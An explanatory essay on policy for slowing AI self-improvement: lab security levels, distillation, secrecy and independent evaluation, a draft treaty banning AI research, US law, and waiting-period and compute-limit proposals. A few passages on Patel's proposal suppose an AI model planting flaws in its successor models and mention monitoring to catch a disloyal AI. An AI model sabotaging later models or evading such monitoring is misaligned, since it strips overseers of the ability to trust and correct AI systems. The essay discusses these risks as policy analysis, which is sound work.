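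The most important principle at every level above the first is compartmentalisation, which means dividing up knowledge so that few people have all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit of sharing research only with those who need it. Level 3 adds official compartments with codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. At level 4, encryption and the computers' operating systems keep even privileged users out of compartments they don't belong to. At level 5, nobody may belong to more than one of the most sensitive compartments.

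A method is less likely to leak if fewer people know it. For example, if 200 people know a method and each independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 87 percent. If only 20 people know it, the chance falls to about 18 percent.

But AI researchers often need to combine knowledge from several areas. When a large training run crashes, the cause could be the model's design, the data or the way thousands of chips communicate, and a researcher who can see only one of these may not find it. Compartments would also hinder AI assistants. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an assistant with access to a company's whole codebase could reveal protected information to someone who shouldn't see it. Giving each compartment its own assistant would reduce that risk, but none of the assistants could use everything the company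 knows. Strict secrecy could therefore slow the company's self-improvement loop.

On the other hand, if AI does most of the research, fewer people need to know the methods. A company could then have fewer people able to leak them, but it would have to protect the AI and its records much more carefully.

These levels are based on expert judgement, and nobody has tested whether they work as intended. They draw on a workshop in May 2025 and related exercises with 20 specialists, mostly from security. Only one had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the attacks than the drawbacks of defending against them. The specialists mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about whether the benefits of the higher levels justified the disruption. Those with a traditional cybersecurity background were more sceptical of shielded rooms than those who came from intelligence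 work.

The attacker classes may also go out of date, because they are based on the assumption that a group's size and budget determine its skill. AI that is good at hacking could let a small group do what used to take a large one.

Outsiders don't know what level each company has reached, but AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) notes that Google's documentation for Gemini 2.5 described the model as "aligned with RAND SL2", the second level of RAND's earlier scale for protecting weights. According to the article, the fifth level would be too expensive for any single company. A company that accepted the cost could also fall behind less careful rivals.

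Companies have to start protecting their methods before they have a dangerous one, because shielded buildings and vetting programmes can take years to set up, perhaps longer than a fast takeoff would allow. In RAND's report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe what it would take to protect a given method from a given attacker. They take no position on which methods deserve protection, so the report doesn't help a company decide whether to start.

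### How methods spread

Companies can stop publishing the methods they now choose to share, but they have less control over what their employees remember. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told senators in April that algorithmic secrets often amount to a few sentences. She said researchers frequently carry them in their heads from one employer or country to another (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*).

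Exit procedures can stop a departing researcher from taking files, and confidentiality agreements may discourage them from talking, but the researcher still remembers which approaches worked. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, also refuses to enforce most contracts that bar employees from joining a competitor. Dividing research into compartments helps more than exit procedures or confidentiality agreements, because it limits what each person knows.

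Theft is the route that better security can do most about. Toner gave three examples:

- In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- In January 2026 a US court convicted Linwei Ding, who had taken large amounts of confidential information from Google while working there. Much of it concerned the company's AI chips.
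- In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading AI companies.

Level 3 is meant to stop insiders like Ding. A breach like Mercor's is harder for an AI company to prevent, because the company also relies on its supplier's security.

Distillation, or training on another model's answers, doesn't require breaking into anything. According to Toner, Anthropic concluded that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had tried to distill Claude through over 16 million exchanges from more than 24,000 accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which may not look suspicious for a business customer. Anthropic considers the attempts a breach of its terms of service.

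Distillation can't copy a whole model. Developers mostly use it to produce training data, which lets them shorten or skip some of their own work. Toner thinks it is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up, and points out that their researchers are innovative. She also warns that strict defences would block some legitimate customers and could distract from other threats. A company can watch for suspicious use and close accounts, but the only sure way to prevent distillation is to stop selling access to the model.

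Security cannot prevent another developer from discovering the same method independently. This is more likely once developers have seen a product that proves the method works, as happened with OpenAI's reasoning method. A company that wants to keep a major method secret for longer may therefore have to keep the resulting product private too.

### Withholding since GPT-2

AI companies have held back models and methods since at least 2019. In February of that year, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but released only a small version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

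By then, two computer science graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They released it in August, six months after OpenAI's announcement. The staged release gave researchers time to study possible misuse, but it is hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse of the smaller ones.

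GPT-2 is weak evidence about whether companies can keep their methods secret, because OpenAI had described the method in a paper from the start. In 2020, OpenAI also published a detailed account of GPT-3, but sold access to the model instead of releasing the weights. About two years later, Meta trained a model of the same size and offered the weights to researchers.

OpenAI went further with GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, design, training data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. Other companies became more secretive too. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind was holding back some papers on generative AI for six months.

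Restricted sharing has worked less well. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and someone posted them publicly within about a week. Anyone could then run the model, and Meta could not take it back.

Companies have also kept finished models to themselves for a time. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that had reached gold-medal standard in a leading mathematics competition, but the company did not plan to release it for months. According to the AI Frontiers article published that month, companies are likely to do this more often as AI gets better at research, because selling a model that speeds up research would also speed up rivals.

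Secrecy has usually delayed others by months, or by a year or two at most. The delay may matter more if progress speeds up, since AI would then improve more in six months. But we can't tell from these cases what a company could achieve by protecting both its methods and its products as strictly as RAND's upper security levels require, because no company is known to have tried. It is also hard to separate the effect of secrecy from that of having more chips, which is partly why people disagree about how much advantage the secrets give.

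### The cost to outside checking

The same secrecy keeps outsiders from checking what a company says about its AI. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which showed a sudden jump in capability, it said that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance, and that it had interviewed the people responsible. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes the company as calling this its most direct evidence, but also the piece it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive.

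The alternative is to let a few trusted outsiders see the evidence. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon made a similar commitment. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Its unnamed sources said the companies feared that evaluators working in their offices might take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

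Two days later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it could help malicious users or is commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic could still require some redactions.

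The terms vary from one review to the next. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic redact the review or veto its publication, but Anthropic did neither. For the November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

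This reason deserves some weight, because if sharing methods speeds up the whole field, a detailed public account of how Anthropic became faster could make a runaway more likely. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and outsiders can't tell which purpose a given redaction serves. The analysis of possible bottlenecks is among the missing material, as Mowshowitz notes, so readers have to rely on METR's statement that it found none that would prevent further acceleration.

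An earlier document shows what can get lost when only a company's summary is public. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but also said those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A reader of the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

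Toner is more optimistic about combining secrecy with disclosure. She told the Senate that the information the public most needs overlaps very little with trade secrets. Her examples include test results, the goals that companies train models to pursue, and data on how far AI has automated AI research. The first two seem right, since a company can report that a model failed a safety test without revealing how it trained the model. The third is harder to separate from trade secrets, because the compute records and unreleased scores that METR used in its assessment would also interest a competitor.

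Toner suggests that auditors can examine sensitive material in the company's own offices under a confidentiality agreement. This also limits how many copies leave the building, which matters because attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its paid access to public AI models in March and tried unsuccessfully to reach its internal data in May. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive.

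Before METR's assessment appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on judgements whose basis they can't see. Private audits don't solve this problem. An auditor can verify a company's accounts because accountants agree on how to keep them, but researchers have no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, and companies don't make standardised claims about it that an auditor could confirm or reject. If only six people can examine the evidence, other researchers can't find their mistakes or improve on their methods.

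Lawmakers have run into the same obstacle. On November 27 Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons' business committee, wrote to Anthropic to ask why it had redacted METR's report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on December 4, refusing to give the committee the full report or the missing information but accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White 2026). Mowshowitz has suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full report, which the company would find much harder to refuse.

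## Could a law or treaty forbid publishing AI algorithms?

A company that guards its own methods can't stop a university or a rival from publishing equivalent ones. A government might prevent this within its own borders with a ban, which a treaty could extend to other countries. The most developed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit co-founded by Yudkowsky that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. A closely related text accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction.

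### Why limits on computing would need limits on research

The MIRI draft mainly limits computation. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored facilities. People could still use existing AI. The halt would last until researchers had a years-long record of solving alignment problems, which might take decades.

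If algorithms kept improving, these limits would weaken every year. At the threefold annual rate that Scher and colleagues assume, a little over four years from now an unmonitored run of 10^22 operations would achieve what takes 10^24 today. At Ho's tenfold rate, that would happen in two years. Governments would have to keep lowering the limits until they were monitoring home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and also consider wrong.

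Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the computation needed for training 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of progress. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest the gain was much larger for the biggest developers. Another such jump could make the limits obsolete with little warning.

Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research too, although they call this "normally a bad idea".

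### What Article VIII would restrict

Both texts deal with research in an Article VIII. The table combines their categories.

| Type of research | Reason for restricting it |
|---|---|
| Better methods for training general-purpose AI | A permitted training run could produce a much more capable model |
| Training spread over many sites, or on consumer hardware | Inspectors watch large data centres and would miss it |
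| Approaches to AI other than machine learning | They might need far less computing than the limits assume |
| Better AI chips and new ways to make them | Efficient chips are easier to hide, and new factories could escape monitoring |

Decentralised training could get around the limit of 16 chips. Running at half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two weeks for 10^22 operations and four years for 10^24. If someone could link fifty such clusters over the internet without losing efficiency, they could complete the 10^24 run in about a month, and no single site would exceed the limit.

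The category of other approaches covers Byrnes's scenario, in which a new kind of algorithm needs very little hardware. Scher and colleagues mention brain-inspired AI and fast genetic algorithms as possible targets. Their MIRI draft would restrict such work only if it would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or make the treaty harder to verify. *Article VIII*, the version from the book If Anyone Builds It, is broader and covers all research into approaches beyond machine learning. It also names consumer hardware, which the MIRI draft leaves for a possible later update.

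An international office would sort restricted research into two groups, controlled and banned. Controlled research could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and made it available for review. It would be illegal to conduct, fund, teach or publish banned research. Scher and colleagues suggest governments could start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. Their draft would exempt work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

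The MIRI draft leaves unclear how much ordinary research it would ban. It covers training methods that would "significantly" raise capabilities or "dramatically" reduce the computing needed. But a threefold gain in a year is only about 2 percent a week, and much of it could come from individually unimportant papers. The commentary on the draft acknowledges that the ban would have to cover all research that might make AI more efficient to train. A researcher who found a 2 percent improvement couldn't tell from the treaty whether publishing it was legal, and the office could change the definitions later.

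### How Article IX would check compliance

Under Article IX, each country would have an agency that keeps in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punishes violations, and provides a secure way to report restricted discoveries made by accident. International checks could include interviews with researchers, monitoring of where they work, and auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research. In the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials conduct the interviews, and the researcher's own government may oversee them. Article IX in the book *If Anyone Builds It* has an international agency conduct them instead, and adds monitoring of researchers' whereabouts.

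Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because few people do the most important work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Intelligence agencies could monitor the leading companies' technical staff, but not everyone who might publish a useful algorithm.

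Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods. An unfamiliar method would be evidence that someone had done restricted research. These checks could expose a secret discovery when someone tried to use it at scale, even if every interview had failed to uncover it. They wouldn't catch a handful of people developing a new approach on ordinary computers, and Scher and colleagues admit that such projects would be hard to find.

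The draft assumes that AI systems can't yet contribute much to building better ones. That was reasonable in August 2025, but a year later Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development, by the company's own estimate. If copies of a model do the research in a data centre that is supposedly serving customers, interviewing human researchers reveals little. Inspectors would have to monitor what people ask existing models to do, and Scher and colleagues warn that this would require more invasive controls than their draft contains.

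### What American law allows

American export rules already restrict sharing some technology with foreigners, but they mostly allow publication. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the relevant regulation as of August 2026, exempts unclassified technology and software that its owner has made public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough. The exemption also covers a manuscript that a researcher submits to a foreign journal for publication.

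Suppose the government put a certain training method on its list of controlled technology. A company might need a licence to explain the method to one foreign engineer in its own office, because the law treats that as a "deemed export". Yet if the company posted the method publicly online, the method would no longer be subject to the rules.

The regulation has exceptions for some encryption software and for files that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The government could add a third for AI training code. An exception for research papers would go much further, because both existing ones cover files that make a machine do something.

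In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to control model weights. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explained that advanced models could help people attack computer networks or develop weapons of mass destruction. Its new control applied only to the most advanced closed models. Akin Gump's law firm summary, *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion*, notes that the control did not cover weights that anyone could download. A developer could therefore have escaped it by releasing the weights publicly.

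Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would rescind and replace it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights in American law. Its fate shows how easily a new administration can drop such controls, but provides little evidence about whether they would work.

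The Constitution is a more lasting obstacle to a publication ban. The First Amendment protects free speech, and courts are especially reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before publishing an encryption program. A federal judge held in 1996 that source code is speech, and an appeals court panel ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1999 by two votes to one. The court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

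This protection has limits. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The appeals court agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law targeted what the program did and not the ideas it expressed. The same reasoning could support a ban on publishing AI training code, but a ban on explaining the method in English would be much harder to defend. A good programmer or an AI system can often turn such an explanation into working code, so a ban on code alone, though the most likely to survive in court, might achieve very little.

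A treaty wouldn't solve this problem, because a treaty can't override the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court explained in *Reid v. Covert* (1957). The government has more freedom to attach conditions to research it funds or security clearances it grants.

### Secrecy over nuclear weapons

The nearest thing to a publication ban in American law is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. It made information about designing atomic weapons and producing their fuel secret unless officials chose to release it. Such information is "born secret", meaning the restriction applies even if a private citizen works it out without seeing government files. Scher and colleagues use the Act as a model, including the agency that makes day-to-day decisions about what is covered.

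The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the government can constitutionally forbid publishing an AI algorithm. In 1979 the government argued that a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works was too dangerous to publish, and it obtained a court order stopping *The Progressive* from printing it. The journalist had no security clearance and had written the article from public sources and interviews. About six months later a newspaper printed similar information, which defeated the purpose of the order, and the government dropped the case. A judge might accept the same argument about an algorithm that could produce superintelligence, but the government would first have to persuade the judge that the danger was comparable.

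Building a nuclear bomb has always taken more than ideas. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design one from public information, and in about three years they produced a credible design. They still couldn't have built it without enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to make and fairly easy for governments to monitor.

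AI chips are the closest equivalent to nuclear fuel, but companies buy them in huge numbers for ordinary business. Knowledge of AI is much more widespread than knowledge of the bomb was in 1946, when most of the American experts had worked on a single government project. Nuclear secrecy probably delayed some countries in building a bomb, but it is weak evidence that governments could stop AI methods from spreading once they were public.

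### Restrictions on cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics of secret codes, is closer to AI because the dangerous thing is often an algorithm that runs on ordinary computers. Until 1996 the United States classified encryption as a military technology and restricted its export, but the controls ultimately failed. Under a 1951 law, the government can also stop inventors from disclosing or using what they describe in a patent application, and it has issued hundreds of such orders for cryptography.

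The issue returned in late 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had each discovered, during tests of models they hadn't yet released, that some of the codes used to secure the internet were weaker than people had thought. Reuters then reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, was considering broad restrictions on such research. In the Reuters story, which appeared as Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), two unnamed people described the proposals:

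- People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive work on cryptography.
- The NSA would get the first look at any significant code-breaking discovery.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in cryptographic algorithms.

Reuters couldn't establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them. Its sources said Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already paused such research at the NSA's request, Anthropic in October and Google in November. On December 8 the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

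If the sources are right, the government stopped a line of research at three leading companies within about two months and without a new law. It might be able to stop work on a dangerous method of improving AI in the same way. A few large companies have strong reasons to cooperate with the government, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said publicly that officials were right to decide "who sees what when" in this area. University researchers and foreign companies have fewer reasons to cooperate.

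But the companies don't think stopping research is the answer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The two companies are still keeping their methods secret, which is consistent with this view because a company can continue its research while withholding the results until others have had time to protect themselves.

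Independent security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the NSA's effort would fail because foreign companies would do the same research. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. One of the unnamed sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, while some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

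A weakness in a code can also be kept secret for a limited time, to let people move to newer cryptography. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. Once most of the world has done so, publishing the weaknesses will do much less harm. No similar switch would protect people from a method that speeds up AI self-improvement. The method would remain dangerous until people knew how to control the AI it produced, so it might have to stay secret for decades.

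### What a ban would cost researchers

A general ban would interfere with academic freedom far more than a delay in publishing some weaknesses would. Professors couldn't teach certain methods, and a student could commit an offence by posting code. Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe. They suggest that countries could consider extending the concept of crimes against humanity to researchers who deliberately try to build superintelligence at humanity's expense.

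They reply that the ban would restrict little outside AI, even if it had to restrict a lot within it. They point out that biologists at a 1975 conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to voluntary guidelines that ruled out some dangerous experiments with DNA. But those guidelines restricted particular experiments and left biologists free to publish the rest of their work. A ban on making AI more efficient would cover much of what AI researchers do.

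The ban could also help governments abuse their power, because it lets them track researchers and decide which ideas are too dangerous to share. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but think the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might otherwise control the first superintelligence. Their argument holds only if superintelligence is near enough and dangerous enough to justify powers that governments could misuse immediately.

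Safety research would suffer too, because it is often hard to separate from work on capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want. It also made language models much more useful, so a strict regulator might have banned it.

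The treaty offers two partial solutions. Regulators could classify such work as Controlled, and researchers could still study existing models. Safety researchers could make progress during the halt if the main alignment problems already appear in those models. If the problems appear only in more capable systems, researchers would have to solve them largely in theory and would struggle to show that their solutions worked. Reviewers would also need access to methods that the treaty stops people from publishing. The AI 2040 plan, which would publish nearly everything except the weights, was partly meant to avoid this problem.

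### What a ban could not take back

A ban would not affect methods that are already public, such as the transformer and mixture-of-experts, which the draft treaty deals with through its limits on computing. A ban could still be valuable because it would stop new methods from making those limits obsolete. But waiting makes the treaty harder to design. If efficiency triples every year, a limit that takes effect a year late has to be a third as high to be equally strict, or a tenth as high at the tenfold rate.

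Developers have also released models that exceed the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B took about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 operations to train. The treaty would prohibit training such a model from scratch, but existing copies would remain on people's computers.

Such copies can spread widely. A November 2026 investigation by the US House of Representatives' Homeland Security Committee and its committee on China found American companies of all sizes using Chinese open-weight models (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The models are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the leading closed ones. A company can also rename one and build it into another product without disclosing where the model came from.

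IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises details that two companies gave the committees. Airbnb runs modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day between the company and its guests and hosts. DoorDash, a food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models and estimated that it would need six months to replace one that is part of a larger system. Both companies said they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so officials cannot use sales or contracts to learn how widely people use the models.

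Existing trade restrictions don't stop Americans from downloading the GLM models, even though their developer, Zhipu, is on a US government list that restricts exports to the company. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The committees add that a user could remove the model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

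These examples concern finished models, and algorithms are even easier to copy. If the United States banned its own researchers from publishing, Chinese developers could still publish their algorithms, and Americans could read them. The committees think much of China's apparent progress comes from using distillation to extract the abilities of American models. Other observers attribute more of it to Chinese developers' own research. An American publication ban would not stop progress in either case, because neither distillation nor independent research depends on American papers.

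A ban by one country might still slow others a little. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if only the United States stopped developing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, they thought another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want the coalition to pressure countries that refuse to join, starting with diplomacy and economic sanctions. They don't rule out stronger action to disrupt a project that tries to build superintelligence anyway.

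American politics is moving away from such a ban. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal contracts and sensitive infrastructure, but also want the United States to build open-weight models that can compete with them. China's government has officially called for an open-source AI ecosystem with international influence. *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead* (The News) reports that a congressional advisory body sees this openness as a reason Chinese companies can stay close to the leaders despite having fewer advanced chips. China would therefore give up an important advantage by agreeing to a publication ban.

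China's position could change. The House committees cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If both governments saw open release as a threat to their security, they could agree to restrict it without sharing MIRI's fear of extinction. Neither has proposed a general ban on publishing AI algorithms, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is not enough political support for one today.

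## Could the loop be slowed without restricting what is published?

Anyone can copy a published method, but using it to build a leading model takes a data centre full of chips, which inspectors can visit. Governments could therefore regulate how companies use their chips, or how much of their research they hand over to AI, without restricting papers or code. Supporters call this pacing. Leicht (2026) explains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that it differs from a pause because it aims to choose a speed, slower when institutions can't keep up and faster when they can. Leicht adds that "no one knows what that means" in practice.

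Rules that slow the loop without restricting publication have to work on a developer who has read everything public and has enough chips to use it. That developer could be a company the rules cover, a domestic company they miss, or a company in another country.

### A wait before a new model can help build the next

The best-known proposal comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he argued that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he set out five principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

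Amodei suggests a waiting period after a company trains a significantly more capable model, during which nobody could use that model to improve future frontier models. The wait would be 60 to 90 days at first, according to a passage quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Researchers could keep using the previous model in the meantime. The aim is to prevent companies from reaching "full RSI", meaning self-improvement with no human intervention or understanding. Amodei doesn't want to stop companies from using AI in their research, since they have used it for years to filter data and speed up their chips' arithmetic.

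Suppose a company finishes a better model every 60 days, and each one makes research 20 percent faster than the last. If its researchers must wait 60 days to use each new model, they always use the second-newest one and work about 17 percent more slowly than they would without the wait. If new models start to arrive every 30 days, the same wait keeps the researchers two models behind, and they work about 31 percent more slowly. The wait slows a company more as its progress speeds up, which fits Amodei's comparison with a control rod in a nuclear reactor.

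The total delay would still be modest. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, calculates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are generous because they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) gives a similar estimate for superintelligence, but it also uses the AI Futures Project's model, so it is not independent confirmation. A wait of this length wouldn't provide the extra year or two that Amodei had argued could greatly reduce the risk.

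Anthropic has made a smaller commitment, promising as an experiment not to use a new frontier model for capability research in the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that a company that kept this up throughout a takeoff would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Claude separate the start of a runaway from dangerous AI, which would make the waits total 84 days. Postponing a training run while research continues does even less. Lifland's model suggests that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

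Enforcing a wait requires proof of which model a company has and when training finished. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that companies file a hash with an auditor. A hash is a short code computed from the model's weights, and changing even one weight produces a different code. The company could use that version only for safety testing until the wait was over, except in emergencies. The minimum wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90.

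Under annawang's rule, a company could keep training the model during the wait. A stricter rule would stop that too, but companies might then submit fewer versions for testing, and unused improvements would pile up until the next training run. The hash also doesn't show how anyone used the model, so an auditor would need records of its use inside the company and would have to distinguish ordinary programming from research on the next model.

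### Should the public get the model first?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel likes the waiting period but would require the model to be available to the public during it. In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) proposes at least 90 days of public access before a model may help build its successor. The company could keep the weights private and sell access as usual. It could also take time to add safeguards before releasing the model, but the 90 days would begin only on release.

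Otherwise, Patel expects companies to release less and less of their best work. Preparing a model for the public involves legal work, safeguards, and training in skills such as making slides, none of which helps the company build the next model. Releases may also become unpopular if each one threatens more jobs. A company that expects to reach superintelligence first has less to gain from selling its current model.

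Amodei's waiting period would do little about this. A company could keep a new model private for the 60 days and then use it for research without releasing it. It might even release the model later than it does now, because foreign rivals could use a released model for their own research while its maker waited. Patel's amendment would let a company use a model for research only after the public had used it for three months. The company might still have a newer model in testing, but it couldn't use that model to build the next one.

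Some people think the best internal models are already too dangerous to release. Patel answers that a company that can't trust its safeguards with the public shouldn't trust the same model to build its successor, where it might plant flaws in later models. This argument is persuasive if the danger is that the model misbehaves, but less so if the danger comes from users. A model that behaves well under supervision in a data centre might still give dangerous help to one of millions of customers who tried hard enough to trick it. Patel thinks the monitoring needed to catch such customers is also needed to catch a disloyal AI, but a company's own researchers, unlike some potential customers, aren't trying to build a biological weapon.

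The amendment would also speed up diffusion. Rivals would have at least three months to study each model's answers and distil them before its maker could use it for research. Patel suggests that public models could refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign developers couldn't run their own self-improvement loops with them. Refusals wouldn't stop rivals from distilling the model's other skills, and users may find ways around them. The refusals would also stop independent researchers from testing how well the model does AI research, the ability that matters most for the loop.

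### Limits on research compute

Governments could limit how many chips companies use for AI research, instead of using a waiting period to restrict which AI can do it. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a company use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve outside users and at least 25 percent for safety research. A company with a million chips would then have at most 50,000 left to train new models, test ideas and run the AI systems that do its research.

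Companies would be tempted to label ordinary research as safety research. Lifland and colleagues would therefore make them publish nearly all the code and results from the share set aside for safety, so that auditors wouldn't have to decide what counts as safety research. A company that used this share to improve its models would be giving the improvements to its competitors. A ban on publishing algorithms would make this kind of enforcement much harder.

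The effect of such limits depends on whether chips are a bottleneck. Suppose better algorithms give a company 100 times today's research labour, but a limit cuts its compute for experiments to a tenth. The table shows the resulting pace of progress relative to today's, calculated using the formula with the substitution parameter ρ and equal weights on labour and compute.

| How easily labour replaces compute | Experimental compute unchanged | Experimental compute cut to a tenth |
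|---|---|---|
| Easily (ρ = 0.5) | 30 | 27 |
| Moderately (ρ = 0) | 10 | 3.2 |
| With difficulty (ρ = −0.5) | 3.3 | 0.4 |

In the top row, the limit hardly matters because the AI researchers can do without most of the experiments. In the bottom row, research is slower than today even with 100 times the labour. The evidence doesn't show which row is closest to the truth.

Lifland and colleagues propose a limit that would also cover the chips running the AI researchers. Such a limit slows progress at first in all three cases, but each gain in efficiency lets the permitted chips run more AI researchers. If labour can replace experiments, the limit therefore weakens unless regulators keep tightening it. Lifland and colleagues want the government to measure the capabilities of leading models and adjust the required shares accordingly.

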